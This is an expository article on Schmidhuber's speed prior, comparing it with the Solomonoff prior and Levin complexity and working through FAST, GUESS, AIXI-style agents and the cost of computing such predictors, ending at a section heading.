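# Why the speed prior prices the environment's computation but not the agent's own

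## Programs as hypotheses, and the two computations involved

In algorithmic information theory, a speed prior is a rule for assigning probabilities to sequences of symbols before any of the symbols have been observed. It treats computer programs as possible explanations of the sequence, and gives a program less weight the longer it is and the longer it takes to print the data. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first speed prior in 2002 as a computable alternative to Ray Solomonoff's earlier prior, which depends only on program length and cannot be computed exactly. *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the speed prior as based on the fastest way of describing an object, rather than the shortest way, as in Solomonoff's prior.

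"Fastest" here describes the program that prints the data. Predicting with the prior requires a second computation to work out what all the programs that fit the data imply about the next symbol. The definition has no term for this computation.

### Weighing every program that fits

In sequence prediction, a source emits bits one at a time, and after each bit the predictor gives probabilities for the next. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) gives weather forecasting and the number series in IQ tests as examples. A predictor that knew the source's distribution μ would use it. One that does not know μ can give each distribution in a class of candidates a starting weight and predict with the weighted average, which is called a Bayesian mixture. Each new bit shifts weight towards the candidates that gave it a high probability. If the class contains μ, the mixture does not do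 much worse than a predictor that knows μ. When the informed predictor's loss is L, the mixture's expected loss is at most L plus a term of order √L. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) starts from this bound.

Solomonoff, in work that began in 1964, let the class include everything a computer can generate. To make this precise, the theory uses monotone Turing machines. Such a machine reads its program from an input tape in one direction only and has work tapes on which it can move back and forth. It also writes to an output tape in one direction only, so a printed bit is final and the output can only grow. A program $p$ computes a string $x$, written $p \to x$, if the machine prints $x$ after reading all of $p$ and nothing beyond it. Some monotone machines are universal, meaning that they can imitate any other monotone machine when given a suitable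 input prefix. The theory uses one fixed universal machine, $U$, for all its measurements.

A program that keeps printing is a candidate for the whole stream of observations, hence the name hypothesis program. One that prints 0101... forever settles the millionth bit as definitely as the first. When the data depart from a program's output, that program drops out. Those that remain all agree about the past and may disagree about what comes next, so the predictor needs weights for them. The Solomonoff prior $M$ supplies weights by length:

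$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,\to\,x}2^{-|p|}$$

$|p|$ is the length of $p$ in bits. Fair coin flips produce $p$ with probability $2^{-|p|}$, so $M(x)$ is the probability that $U$, reading coin flips as its input, prints something that begins with $x$. Each extra bit halves a program's weight. Running time does not affect the weight, so a program that needs a trillion years to print its next bit counts as much as one of the same length that prints it at once.

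Data with chance in them need no separate treatment. A program can consist of a short decoder followed by bits that pick out one outcome of a noisy process, and summing over all choices of those bits gives back the probabilities of the process. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, note that one can equally define $M$ as a mixture over all lower semicomputable semimeasures. "Lower semicomputable" means that some program can approximate the values from below. A semimeasure is a function ν on strings that gives the empty string at most 1 and satisfies

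$$\nu(x)\ \ge\ \nu(x0)+\nu(x1).$$

If equality held throughout, ν would be an ordinary probability measure. The inequality allows for programs that print $x$ and then nothing more.

The probability that bit $b$ follows $x$ is $M(xb)/M(x)$, which is the share of the weight of programs printing $x$ that belongs to those printing $b$ next. Suppose, unrealistically, that only three programs print 0101. A 3-bit program keeps alternating, a 5-bit program prints only 1s from then on, and another 5-bit program prints nothing more. Their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/32, so $M(0101)$ is 6/32. The next bit is 0 with probability 4/6 and 1 with probability 1/6, and the remaining 1/6 is the probability that no bit follows. Solomonoff normalization, a standard correction, divides that remainder between 0 and 1 in proportion to their probabilities, which gives 4/5 and 1/5.

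Such a predictor learns because the weight of a program that prints the true stream limits how many times it can predict badly. Suppose that some 30-bit program prints the true stream. Then $M(x)$ can never fall below $2^{-30}$, however long $x$ becomes, because the sum always includes that program's weight. But $M(x)$ at least halves whenever the predictor gives probability one half or less to the bit that then arrives, so this can happen at most 30 times over the whole infinite stream. Hutter's bound uses the same idea to limit the sum of the squared differences between 1 and the predicted probability of each true bit. That sum is at most about 0.35 times the length of the shortest program for the stream.

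Nobody can compute $M$, because a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may print the right bit on the next one, and no general method can determine whether it will. We can approximate $M(x)$ from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer and adding the weight of each that succeeds, but we can't tell how far the total still is from $M(x)$.

### What it costs to generate and what it costs to predict

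The generation time of a hypothesis program $p$ is the number of steps, $t(p,x)$, that $p$ takes on $U$ to output the observations $x$. It is infinite if $p$ never outputs $x$. The prediction time is the number of steps the predictor takes to make its prediction. For an agent, it is the number of steps the agent takes to choose its action.

If the program that prints 0101... needs three steps per bit, it generates the first hundred bits in 300 steps. Suppose a predictor that has seen those bits weighs every program of up to 30 bits, giving up on each after 300 steps. There are $2^{31}-2$ bit strings of length 1 to 30, or about 2.1 billion, and the predictor has to start running all of them because it can't tell what $U$ will print just by looking at a string. This takes up to about 640 billion steps. At a billion steps a second, a computer would generate the data in less than a millionth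 of a second but could need almost eleven minutes for the prediction. With a limit of 40 bits, the prediction could take more than a week, while generating the data would still take 300 steps.

These figures are upper estimates, because most programs print a wrong bit early and can be dropped, and programs with the same opening bits share their first steps. In this case, a predictor with a built-in test for repeating patterns would find the answer almost immediately. Prediction time therefore depends on the procedure used, and two procedures that return the same probabilities can differ enormously in how long they take. Generation time depends only on the program and the string it prints, once $U$ is fixed.

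$M$ penalizes neither computation. A speed prior lowers a program's weight in proportion to $t(p,x)$, so it penalizes the computation that generates the data. In the example, it would barely lower the alternating program's weight, but it would cut the weight of any rival that took much longer to produce the same hundred bits. The formula does not include the predictor's eleven minutes.

### An agent that takes turns with its world

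So far the predictor only watches. AIXI, an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, joins $M$ to planning. In each turn the agent sends out an action $a$, and the environment returns an observation $o$ and a reward $r$, together called a percept. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can up to some last turn $m$. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the whole definition in one line. With $e_i$ for the percept in turn $i$, the action that AIXI takes in turn $k$ is

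$$\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\;\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{e_{k+1}}\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;R\cdot W,\qquad W=\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)=e_1\ldots e_m}2^{-|q|}.$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The weight $W$ is $M$, except that the hypothesis program $q$, of length $|q|$, receives the actions as input and must print the observations and rewards. $R$ is the reward still to come, added up from turn $k$ to turn $m$. Sums and maxima alternate to the left of $R$, as the agent averages over what the environment might return and picks its best action at every later turn.

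Planning takes more computation than prediction alone. With two possible actions and ten turns to look ahead, there are 1,024 action sequences, and the agent has to run each program on each of them. Under the same 30-bit limit, choosing one action takes about two trillion runs.

Hutter models the agent and the environment as two Turing machines. In each cycle, the agent writes an action on a shared tape, and the environment reads it. The environment then writes a percept on a second shared tape, and the agent reads it. Each machine's work tape is private, so neither machine has access to the other's intermediate steps. The time index counts completed cycles. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) uses the term "interaction step" instead of "time step" so that readers don't think of computation steps. AIXItl is a variant of AIXI with limits on time and program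 length.

Hutter's example of a coded message shows how little computation time matters in this model. The RSA cipher protects a message with the product of two large primes. Recovering the message from that product requires finding the primes, and no fast method for doing so is known. But the procedure is short to write down, since it consists of factoring the number and then decoding the message. The task is therefore easy for AIXI, which needs very little information to learn a short function. "In AIXI we are not talking about computation time", Hutter writes, and he counts this separation of learning speed from computing speed among the key insights behind the theory.

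The environment does not change while AIXI computes its next action. Most of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, also assumes that "the environment pauses while the agent selects an action", as *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2019) puts it. That paper proposes an alternative in which the agent and environment step in unison, so the state of the world changes while the agent is still choosing. AIXI, by contrast, would receive the same next percept whether it acted at once or thought for a century first.

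The hypothesis program $q$ also reads each action $a_k$ from its input without computing how the agent chose it, so the agent's deliberation adds nothing to the number of steps $q$ takes. An environment in this sense assigns probabilities only to percepts, given the actions. Leike and Hutter state explicitly that it is not a joint distribution over actions and percepts.

### Outside the world or inside it

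Demski and Garrabrant call agents of this kind dualistic. A dualistic agent stands outside its environment and exchanges only actions and observations with it. Their example is Alexei, a man playing a video game, who can hold every possible game in his head and never has to think about himself, because he isn't in any of them. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) uses the same comparison and calls AIXI a Cartesian dualist. The label also fits mathematically. Every environment AIXI considers is computable, or can at least be approximated from below, and AIXI itself is harder to compute than any of them, so none of its hypotheses could contain it.

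Real agents don't fit the dualistic model, and people who work with it generally say so. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a thesis that uses the dualistic model throughout, concedes that real-world agents are "embedded in (and computed by) the environment" and that the theory of their decisions is underdeveloped. An embedded agent's own computation is one of the processes in its environment. Demski and Garrabrant's Emmy, for example, is smaller than the world she wants to predict and made of the same parts as the rest of it, and her choice of action is itself a fact about that world. Orseau and Ring (2012) go furthest in formalizing this, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*. In the full version of their model, the environment performs all of the agent's computations, can alter the agent, and limits its time and memory.

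Emmy's world does not pause between an observation and her response to it. If she deliberates for eleven minutes, those minutes pass in the world, and her deliberation is part of what happens during them. Wyeth and Hutter take a modest step toward modeling this by studying a variant of AIXI whose hypotheses cover actions and percepts in a single sequence, so that a program has to account for both. A program for Emmy's entire world would also have to compute her deliberation, or find a shortcut to its result, before it could print anything that depends on her decision.

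The AIXI model puts the agent and the environment on separate machines, which keeps the two computations separate. Emmy is inside the environment, so the steps of Emmy's prediction are also events that a hypothesis program may have to generate. The first question is therefore which of the two computations a speed penalty counts by definition. The second, harder question is whether that answer still holds when the agent is part of the world it predicts.

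## How the speed prior charges a hypothesis for its running time

In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), Schmidhuber built the speed prior from a procedure that runs all programs at once. He published it separately in *The Speed Prior* (2002). The construction starts from computer scientist Leonid Levin's measure of complexity, which combines a program's length and running time into a single number.

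### Levin complexity

The Levin complexity of a string $x$ is

$$Kt(x)=\min_{p\,\to\,x}\{\,|p|+\log_2 t(p,x)\,\}.$$

Here $t(p,x)$ is the generation time of $p$. Because of the logarithm, doubling the running time raises the score by one, the same as adding one bit to the program. A 20-bit program that prints $x$ in 1,024 steps scores 20 + 10 = 30. A 25-bit program that prints it in 8 steps scores 25 + 3 = 28, so $Kt(x)$ is at most 28.

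A simpler way to account for time is to fix a time limit and look for the shortest program that meets it. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) defines both this measure and $Kt$. Under a fixed limit of 1,000 steps, a program that takes 1,001 steps is excluded, and one that takes 1,000 is as good as one of the same length that takes 10. $Kt$ has no cutoff and trades time against length at a constant rate.

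The logarithm comes from a search argument. There are $2^l$ bit strings of length $l$, and running each for $t$ steps takes $2^l\cdot t = 2^{\,l+\log t}$ steps. A blind search for a program that prints $x$ therefore takes time roughly exponential in $Kt(x)$. Levin's paper, now online as *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (2026), makes this precise. An algorithm can list all strings with $Kt = n$ in time exponential in $n$, and $Kt$ is minimal, within a constant factor, among functions with this property. The $t$ in the formula is still the running time of a single program, the one that achieves the minimum.

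### Running every program at once

Schmidhuber wanted a procedure that prints every computable string, each about as quickly as the fastest program for that string would if run alone. He compared three candidates.

The algorithm ALPHABET lists all bit strings in order of length, so it reaches a string of $n$ ones only after about $2^n$ other strings. The algorithm SIMPLE runs all programs, giving the first program every second step, the second program every second remaining step, and so on. The $k$-th program therefore gets one step in $2^k$. If that program prints ones at a steady rate, SIMPLE prints $n$ ones in time proportional to $n$. The program is slowed by a factor of $2^k$, which can be huge but doesn't grow with $n$.

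FAST, the third, reduces this slowdown for short programs. In phase $i$, it runs every program $p$ of at most $i$ bits for $2^{\,i-|p|}$ steps. In phase 10, each 1-bit program gets 512 steps, each 5-bit program gets 32 and each 10-bit program gets one. Phase 11 restarts them all with twice as many steps and adds the 11-bit programs. The repetition wastes little time because each phase takes roughly twice as long as the one before.

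A program $p$ prints $x$ in phase $i$ exactly when its generation time is within its allowance, $t(p,x)\le 2^{\,i-|p|}$. Taking logarithms gives $|p|+\log t(p,x)\le i$, so $x$ first appears in phase $\lceil Kt(x)\rceil$.

### From phases to probabilities

FAST also approximates the Solomonoff prior $M$ from below, since the weights $2^{-|p|}$ of the programs that print $x$ in phase $i$ have a sum that rises towards $M(x)$ as $i$ increases. Schmidhuber considers it a defect of $M$ that no computable rule gives a phase by which this sum is complete. He compares using $M$ to picking a phase of FAST at random from a distribution that gives probability zero to every phase whose number a program could compute. He argues that, from any reasonable computational point of view, phases that require unlimited resources should have probability zero instead.

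He replaces this with a postulate about FAST, the most efficient way of computing everything. The total prior probability of all strings that FAST cannot compute within time $t$ should be inversely proportional to $t$. If we double the time, the strings that FAST still cannot compute should have half the total probability.

The 2000 report justifies the postulate by the limited resources of whoever calculated our universe. In a later lecture, Serious Science's *Speed Prior*, Schmidhuber appeals to the files on an ordinary computer. Most took microseconds to compute, a few took hours, and very few took days. This pattern makes it plausible that probability should fall with running time, but it doesn't show that the rate should be $1/t$ rather than, say, $1/t^2$.

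Since each phase of FAST takes about twice as long as the previous one, the postulate suggests giving each phase half the previous phase's probability. Phase $i$ then gets $2^{-i}$, and the speed prior is

$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}2^{-i}\sum_{p\,\to_i\,x}2^{-|p|},$$

where $p\to_i x$ means that $p$ prints $x$ in phase $i$. The inner sum is the approximation to $M(x)$ that FAST has reached by phase $i$. $S_{\text{Fast}}$ averages these approximations, with half the weight on phase 1, a quarter on phase 2, and so on. Like $M$, it is a semimeasure.

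No program prints $x$ before phase $Kt(x)$, so the earlier phases contribute nothing. The weights of the remaining phases add up to at most $2\cdot 2^{-Kt(x)}$, and the inner sum never exceeds 1. A string with high Levin complexity is therefore improbable under $S_{\text{Fast}}$, however many programs print it.

### Drawing a string by tossing coins

Schmidhuber also gives an algorithm, GUESS, that samples strings with the probabilities $S_{\text{Fast}}$ assigns, up to a constant factor.

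1. Toss a coin until it shows heads. If this took $i$ tosses, set the time budget to $2^i$ steps.
2. Start the universal machine $U$ and execute one step at a time. Whenever $U$ asks for another bit of its program, toss the coin to choose the bit, and halve the budget.
3. Stop when the number of steps executed exceeds the budget.

Suppose a 3-bit program prints $x$ in 8 steps. The coin has to produce the program's three bits, which has probability 1/8. Each bit also halves the budget, so the budget must start at 64 or more for 8 steps to remain. That requires at least six tosses in the first stage, which has probability 1/32. GUESS therefore prints $x$ through this program with probability 1/256.

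A program of length $|p|$ that takes $t$ steps needs a starting budget of at least $2^{|p|}\cdot t$, which it gets with probability about $1/(2^{|p|}\cdot t)$. Multiplying by the probability $2^{-|p|}$ of guessing the program gives about $2^{-2|p|}/t$. In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber changes the order of the coin tosses. The budget starts at one step, and each time it runs out, GUESS tosses again to decide whether to double the budget or stop. The probabilities are the same up to a constant.

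Every run of GUESS ends, but Schmidhuber notes that the average running time is unbounded. A run outputs one string without showing how probable that string was. GUESS models how the data might have been produced. A predictor already has the data and has to work out how probable each continuation is.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, describe the same prior using a monkey at a typewriter. For the Solomonoff prior, the monkey types a random program and a machine runs it. For the speed prior, the monkey must first type a maximum running time, in a code that marks its own end, and then the program. If the program hasn't finished within that time, the output is the empty string. Longer limits take more typing, so they are less likely. The limit applies to the program, and this description sets none for a person predicting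 the output.

### Two formulas without phases

Filan and colleagues rewrite $S_{\text{Fast}}$ so that the phases disappear. A program that prints $x$ in phase $i$ also prints it in every later phase, since its allowance only grows. All its later contributions together equal the first one, so its total contribution is $2\cdot 2^{-i-|p|}$, where $i$ is the first phase in which it succeeds. That number is $|p|+\log t(p,x)$ rounded up. Substituting it gives

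$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x)\;\approx\;\sum_{p\,\to\,x}\frac{2^{-2|p|}}{t(p,x)}.$$

The exact value lies between this sum and twice this sum. The sum agrees with the calculation for GUESS and shows that $S_{\text{Fast}}$ penalizes length twice. The first factor of $2^{-|p|}$ is the same as in $M$. The second comes from the schedule of FAST, which gives a program only a fraction $2^{-|p|}$ of the $2^i$ steps in a phase.

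Filan and colleagues propose a second speed prior, which penalizes length only once:

$$S_{Kt}(x)=\sum_{p\,\to\,x}\frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)}.$$

Each program's weight here is $2^{-(|p|+\log t(p,x))}$, where $|p|+\log t(p,x)$ is the quantity that Levin complexity minimizes. We can also write this prior, up to a constant factor, as a sum over phases in which each program that prints $x$ in phase $i$ adds $2^{-i}$, with no further factor for its length.

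The difference matters most for data that involve chance. To print one particular outcome of $n$ fair coin tosses, a program usually needs about $n$ bits to specify it. Penalizing those bits twice roughly squares the outcome's probability, from $2^{-n}$ to $2^{-2n}$. Filan and colleagues prove that $S_{Kt}$ predicts well whenever the data come from a distribution that a program can estimate in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the data's length. For $S_{\text{Fast}}$, they prove this only for deterministic sequences. They suspect that the result fails for sequences that involve chance, but leave the question open.

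Researchers still use weightings both with and without time. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) enumerates programs in a five-instruction language and records two totals for each output, one weighted by program length alone and one that also penalizes running time. It uses length alone for its induction tasks because the calculation then reduces to exact arithmetic and can include every program within the length limit.

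### Two programs, three priors

Suppose two programs print the observations so far. Program A is 100 bits long and takes $2^{10}$ steps, or 1,024. Program B is 90 bits long but takes $2^{30}$ steps, or about a billion. At a billion steps a second, A runs for about a microsecond and B for about a second. The table leaves out the constant factor in $S_{\text{Fast}}$, which is the same for both programs here.

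| Prior | Weight of A | Weight of B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $M$ | $2^{-100}$ | $2^{-90}$ | B ahead by $2^{10}$ |
| $S_{Kt}$ | $2^{-100-10}=2^{-110}$ | $2^{-90-30}=2^{-120}$ | A ahead by $2^{10}$ |
| $S_{\text{Fast}}$ | $2^{-200-10}=2^{-210}$ | $2^{-180-30}=2^{-210}$ | tie |

If A and B were the only candidates and disagreed about the next bit, a predictor using $M$ would give odds of 1,024 to 1 in favor of B's prediction. One using $S_{Kt}$ would give the same odds in favor of A's, and one using $S_{\text{Fast}}$ would give each prediction a probability of one half.

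The three priors differ in how much extra running time one bit of length can offset. $M$ ignores running time, so a shorter program keeps its advantage however long it runs. Being one bit shorter offsets running twice as long under $S_{Kt}$, and four times as long under $S_{\text{Fast}}$. B is 10 bits shorter than A and runs $4^{10}=2^{20}$ times as long, so under $S_{\text{Fast}}$ the two differences cancel exactly.

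So a speed prior can still give a slow program more weight than a fast one. If B were 80 bits long and its running time stayed the same, it would tie with A under $S_{Kt}$ and beat A by a factor of $2^{20}$ under $S_{\text{Fast}}$. Schmidhuber's phrase about the fastest way of describing data is accurate only in the long run.

### Why the fastest programs win in the long run

Filan and colleagues show that $S_{Kt}$ has the two properties that justify calling $S_{\text{Fast}}$ a speed prior. They know of no other distributions that have both.

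The first is the postulate itself, which is a theorem for $S_{Kt}$. If no program can print a string within $t$ steps, every program that prints it takes longer than $t$, so dividing by the running time reduces each program's weight to less than $2^{-|p|}/t$. To avoid double counting, the proof adds up only those strings whose shorter beginnings are all computable within $t$ steps. No program for one of them is the beginning of a program for another, so by the Kraft inequality their weights $2^{-|p|}$ add up to at most 1. The total probability of the strings that cannot be printed within $t$ steps is therefore at most $1/t$. This matches the later wording of the postulate in *The New AI*, where Schmidhuber asks for a probability "at most inversely proportional to t" and refers to computation by any method, without mentioning FAST.

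The second property concerns a growing sequence. Suppose that some program $p^*$ prints the first $n$ symbols in at most $f(n)$ steps, and that a group of slower programs all need at least $g(n)$ steps, where $g$ grows faster than $f$. By the Kraft inequality again, the slower programs together contribute at most $1/g(n)$ to $S_{Kt}$. The program $p^*$ alone contributes at least $2^{-|p^*|}/f(n)$. The ratio of the two is at most

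$$2^{|p^*|}\cdot\frac{f(n)}{g(n)},$$

which goes to zero as $n$ grows. Schmidhuber had proved the corresponding result for $S_{\text{Fast}}$. He concludes that a predictor should expect the continuation $y$ for which $Kt(xy)$ is smallest.

The constant $2^{|p^*|}$ can keep the bound uninformative for a very long time. If $p^*$ has 100 bits and takes $n$ steps, while the slower programs take $n^2$, the bound is $2^{100}/n$. This is uninformative until the sequence has more than $10^{30}$ symbols, which would take about 40 trillion years to observe at a billion symbols a second. $p^*$ outweighs a single slower program of similar length much sooner. For example, it outweighs a 90-bit program that takes $n^2$ steps after 1,024 symbols. The constant is large because it covers the worst case, in which very short, slow programs hold most of the weight.

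The theorem also applies only to programs whose running time grows faster than that of $p^*$. A program that always takes a thousand times as long as $p^*$ keeps a thousandth of the weight it would have if it ran as fast as $p^*$, however long the sequence becomes.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber apply this to data compression. They consider the shortest program that prints $x$ within a given running time and ask how likely it is that a longer running time would allow a still shorter program. If strings come from the Solomonoff prior, the chance falls exponentially with the time since the last improvement, measured on a scale based on the Busy Beaver function. If strings come from the speed prior, the chance is close to zero, because a short program that needs so much time to print $x$ has hardly any weight. They add that this is partly an artifact of their time scale. The Busy Beaver function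 gives the longest time that any halting program of a given length can run, and it grows faster than any computable function. With realistic running times, the decline would be milder.

### What the running time includes

In all these formulas, $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps that $U$ executes from the start of $p$ until it has printed the last symbol of $x$. It includes the steps for reading the program, moving around the work tapes and computing intermediate results that never reach the output. If a program simulates a billion particles to print one detector reading, $t(p,x)$ includes the steps for simulating every particle.

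The running time covers the whole of $x$, so it grows with every observation, and even the true program keeps losing weight. Under $M$, a 30-bit program for the true stream limits the predictor to 30 mistakes, where a mistake means giving the true bit a probability of one half or less. If that program takes three steps per bit, its weight under $S_{Kt}$ after a million bits is $2^{-30}$ divided by three million. The same argument allows at most $30+\log_2(3{,}000{,}000)$ mistakes, or 51, and after a billion bits it allows 61. The predictor still learns, since the number of possible mistakes grows only with the logarithm of the running time.

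The time for the next symbol matters as soon as the predictor considers that symbol. We can return to the three programs that print 0101, of which the 3-bit alternating one continues with 0, one 5-bit program continues with 1 and the other stops. If all three need three steps per symbol, they print 0101 in 12 steps, and the two that continue print a fifth symbol after 15. Then

$$S_{Kt}(0101)=\frac{1/8+1/32+1/32}{12}=\frac1{64},\qquad S_{Kt}(01010)=\frac{1/8}{15}=\frac1{120},\qquad S_{Kt}(01011)=\frac{1/32}{15}=\frac1{480}.$$

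The next bit is 0 with probability 8/15 and 1 with probability 2/15. The remaining 1/3 is the probability that nothing follows, compared with 1/6 under $M$. Normalizing gives 4/5 and 1/5, the same as before, because the two programs that continue are equally fast. But if the alternating program needed a million steps for its fifth symbol, its weight would drop to about one eight-millionth, and the normalized probability of a 1 would exceed 99.99 percent.

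### What the running time leaves out

The predictor has to carry out all the calculations in the last example, but $t(p,x)$ includes none of them. It also excludes the steps of the other programs the predictor runs, including those that print a wrong bit and drop out. In the comparison of A and B, A's generation time is 1,024 steps, even though FAST may need up to $2^{111}$ steps to finish the phase in which A first prints the observations.

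A search reduces the weight of a program $p$ only if the machine performs the search while running $p$. Suppose that the observations are a decoded message, and that $p$ finds the key by trying a million candidates. All million attempts count toward its generation time and reduce its weight. If the predictor instead tries a million keys while looking for a program that fits the data, no program's weight changes.

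The double penalty for length in $S_{\text{Fast}}$ comes from the way FAST divides its time among all programs. It does not penalize the predictor for searching through them, because FAST appears in the definition as a way of generating all possible data, and its schedule is fixed. The value of $S_{\text{Fast}}(x)$ is the same however long a predictor takes to calculate it. $S_{Kt}$ drops the second length penalty and still satisfies the postulate.

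### The same accounting for an agent

Schmidhuber extends the speed prior to agents in *The New AI*. He takes AIXI, replaces $M$ with the speed prior and calls the result AIS. In AIXI's formula, only the weight $W$ changes. Up to a constant factor, it becomes

$$\sum_{q:\;U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}\frac{2^{-2|q|}}{t(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)},$$

where $t(q,a_1\ldots a_m)$ is the number of steps that the environment program $q$ takes to turn the given actions into the observations and rewards.

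Schmidhuber states a guarantee for AIS that resembles the one for AIXI. If the speed prior dominates the true distribution, the probabilities that AIS gives to its next inputs, given its earlier inputs and actions, converge to the true ones. The speed prior dominates a distribution if it gives every string at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the distribution gives it. As in AIXI, the actions appear only as conditions.

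Suppose AIS plays chess against a program, and both compute for a billion steps before each move. After each has made 40 moves, an environment program that simulates the opponent step by step has a generation time of at least 40 billion steps. It reads AIS's moves from its input, which takes a few steps per move. The generation time would be the same if a random player had happened to make the same 40 moves as AIS.

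The agent's actions can change the generation time. A move that puts the opponent in a difficult position may make it compute longer, and an action that switches on a slow machine adds the machine's work to every later observation that depends on it. But when AIS plans ten turns ahead with two possible actions, each of its 1,024 runs of $q$ has its own generation time, and the formula doesn't include their total.

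## How long a speed-prior predictor must itself run

Someone who approximates the Solomonoff prior $M$ never learns how close the running total has come to the true value. $S_{\text{Fast}}$ doesn't have this problem. In any phase of FAST, the weights $2^{-|p|}$ of the programs that print $x$ add up to at most 1, so phase $i$ contributes at most $2^{-i}$ to $S_{\text{Fast}}(x)$. After $k$ phases, the part still missing is at most

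$$2^{-(k+1)}+2^{-(k+2)}+\dots=2^{-k}.$$

A predictor can therefore run FAST phase by phase, add up the contributions, and stop as soon as $2^{-k}$ is small compared with their total. Filan and colleagues use this limit on the missing contributions to work out how long the calculation takes. They require a relative error of at most ε, so with ε = 1 percent the result must lie between 0.99 and 1.01 times the true value.

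### A microsecond to generate, eighty minutes to predict

Suppose a 10-bit program prints $x$ in 1,024 steps. Its length plus the logarithm of its running time is 10 + 10 = 20, so the program first succeeds in phase 20 and contributes $2\cdot 2^{-20}\cdot 2^{-10}=2^{-29}$ in total. Other programs may also print $x$, so $S_{\text{Fast}}(x)$ is at least $2^{-29}$.

For 1 percent accuracy, the missing part must be at most a hundredth of $2^{-29}$. After 35 phases it could still be $2^{-35}$, which is 1/64 of $2^{-29}$ and slightly too large. After 36 phases it is at most 1/128 of $2^{-29}$, so 36 phases are enough.

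Phase $i$ runs $2^l$ programs of each length $l$ up to $i$, for $2^{i-l}$ steps each. Each length therefore takes $2^i$ steps, and the whole phase takes $i\cdot 2^i$. The first $k$ phases together take

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} i\,2^i = 2^{k+1}(k-1)+2$$

steps. For $k=36$ this is $2^{37}\times 35$, or about 4.8 trillion. At a billion steps a second, the program prints $x$ in about a microsecond, and the predictor needs 80 minutes to calculate $S_{\text{Fast}}(x)$.

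The predictor finds the program within the first 20 phases, which take about 40 million steps, or 0.04 seconds of those 80 minutes. It runs the other 16 to confirm that programs that haven't finished yet carry little of the weight. Higher accuracy requires more phases, and each takes slightly more than twice as long as the one before. For an error of 0.1 percent, the predictor needs 39 phases and about 42 trillion steps.

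To predict the next bit, the predictor must compare $S_{\text{Fast}}(x0)$ with $S_{\text{Fast}}(x1)$. It can track both totals in the same run of FAST, but the less likely continuation has a smaller value, which takes more phases to compute to the same relative accuracy.

Under $S_{Kt}$, the same program contributes $2^{-10}/1{,}024=2^{-20}$, which is 512 times as much. The calculation is nevertheless far slower, because of the long programs. A program of more than $k$ bits doesn't run at all in the first $k$ phases, and $S_{Kt}$ penalizes its length only once. It is still possible after $k$ phases that a huge number of programs of $k+1$ bits all print $x$, with weights $2^{-|p|}$ that add up to 1. Only their running time would then reduce their contribution. Since all we know about that time is that the machine needs a step to read each bit, together they could contribute $1/(k+1)$. Filan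 and colleagues add at most $2^{-k}$ for programs that take more than $2^k$ steps, and conclude that the missing part is at most $2/(k+1)$.

Each additional phase halves the upper bound on the missing part for $S_{\text{Fast}}$, but halving it for $S_{Kt}$ takes twice as many phases. To guarantee 1 percent accuracy in the example, the method needs about 210 million phases, and the number of steps has about 63 million digits. This is only an upper bound on the computation needed, so a better method might need far fewer steps.

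### Patternless data and easy data

The slowest case is an $n$-bit string with no pattern that a shorter program could use. A program of roughly $n$ bits can still print the string by containing it. $S_{\text{Fast}}(x)$ is therefore at least $2^{-2n}$ divided by a polynomial in $n$, so the predictor needs about $2n$ phases and about $2^{2n}$ steps, up to a polynomial factor. Each additional observed bit roughly quadruples the time. Ignoring the polynomial factor and the accuracy, 30 observed bits take $2^{60}$ steps, or about 37 years at a billion steps a second.

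The minimum for $S_{Kt}(x)$ is higher, about $2^{-n}$, but the number of phases grows in proportion to $1/S_{Kt}(x)$. So after $n$ observed bits, the predictor may need $2^n$ phases and therefore $2^{2^n}$ steps. For ten bits, $2^{2^{10}}$ is a 309-digit number.

Things look much better if a program $p$ prints the observations in $f(n)$ steps for some polynomial $f$. Then $S_{\text{Fast}}(x)$ is at least $2^{-2|p|}/f(n)$, and the number of steps for the predictor is roughly

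$$\frac{2^{2|p|}}{\varepsilon}\,f(n)\log f(n).$$

The predictor also needs a minimum probability for the continuation that $p$ does not print. Filan and colleagues obtain one from a program that runs $p$ for exactly $n$ symbols and then prints whichever bit they choose. This program must contain $n$, which takes about $2\log n$ bits. The double penalty for length turns these bits into a factor of $n^4$, or a trillion for $n=1{,}000$, but the total remains polynomial.

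The time is polynomial in $n$, but it includes a constant factor of $2^{2|p|}$. This factor is about a million for a 10-bit program and more than $10^{60}$ for a 100-bit one, such as a pseudorandom generator with its seed written into the program. The corresponding bound for $S_{Kt}$ is exponential even on these easy sequences.

| | $S_{\text{Fast}}$ | $S_{Kt}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Time to approximate, any $n$-bit string | at most exponential, $2^{O(n)}$ | at most doubly exponential, $2^{2^{O(n)}}$ |
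| Time if a polynomial-time program prints the sequence | polynomial | at most exponential, $2^{n^{O(1)}}$ |
| Polynomial time for every string | impossible | impossible |
| Errors on a sequence that a polynomial-time program prints | $O(\log n)$ | $O(\log n)$ |
| Extra loss when chance is involved | no useful bound known | $O(\sqrt{n\log n})$ |

### How well the predictor learns

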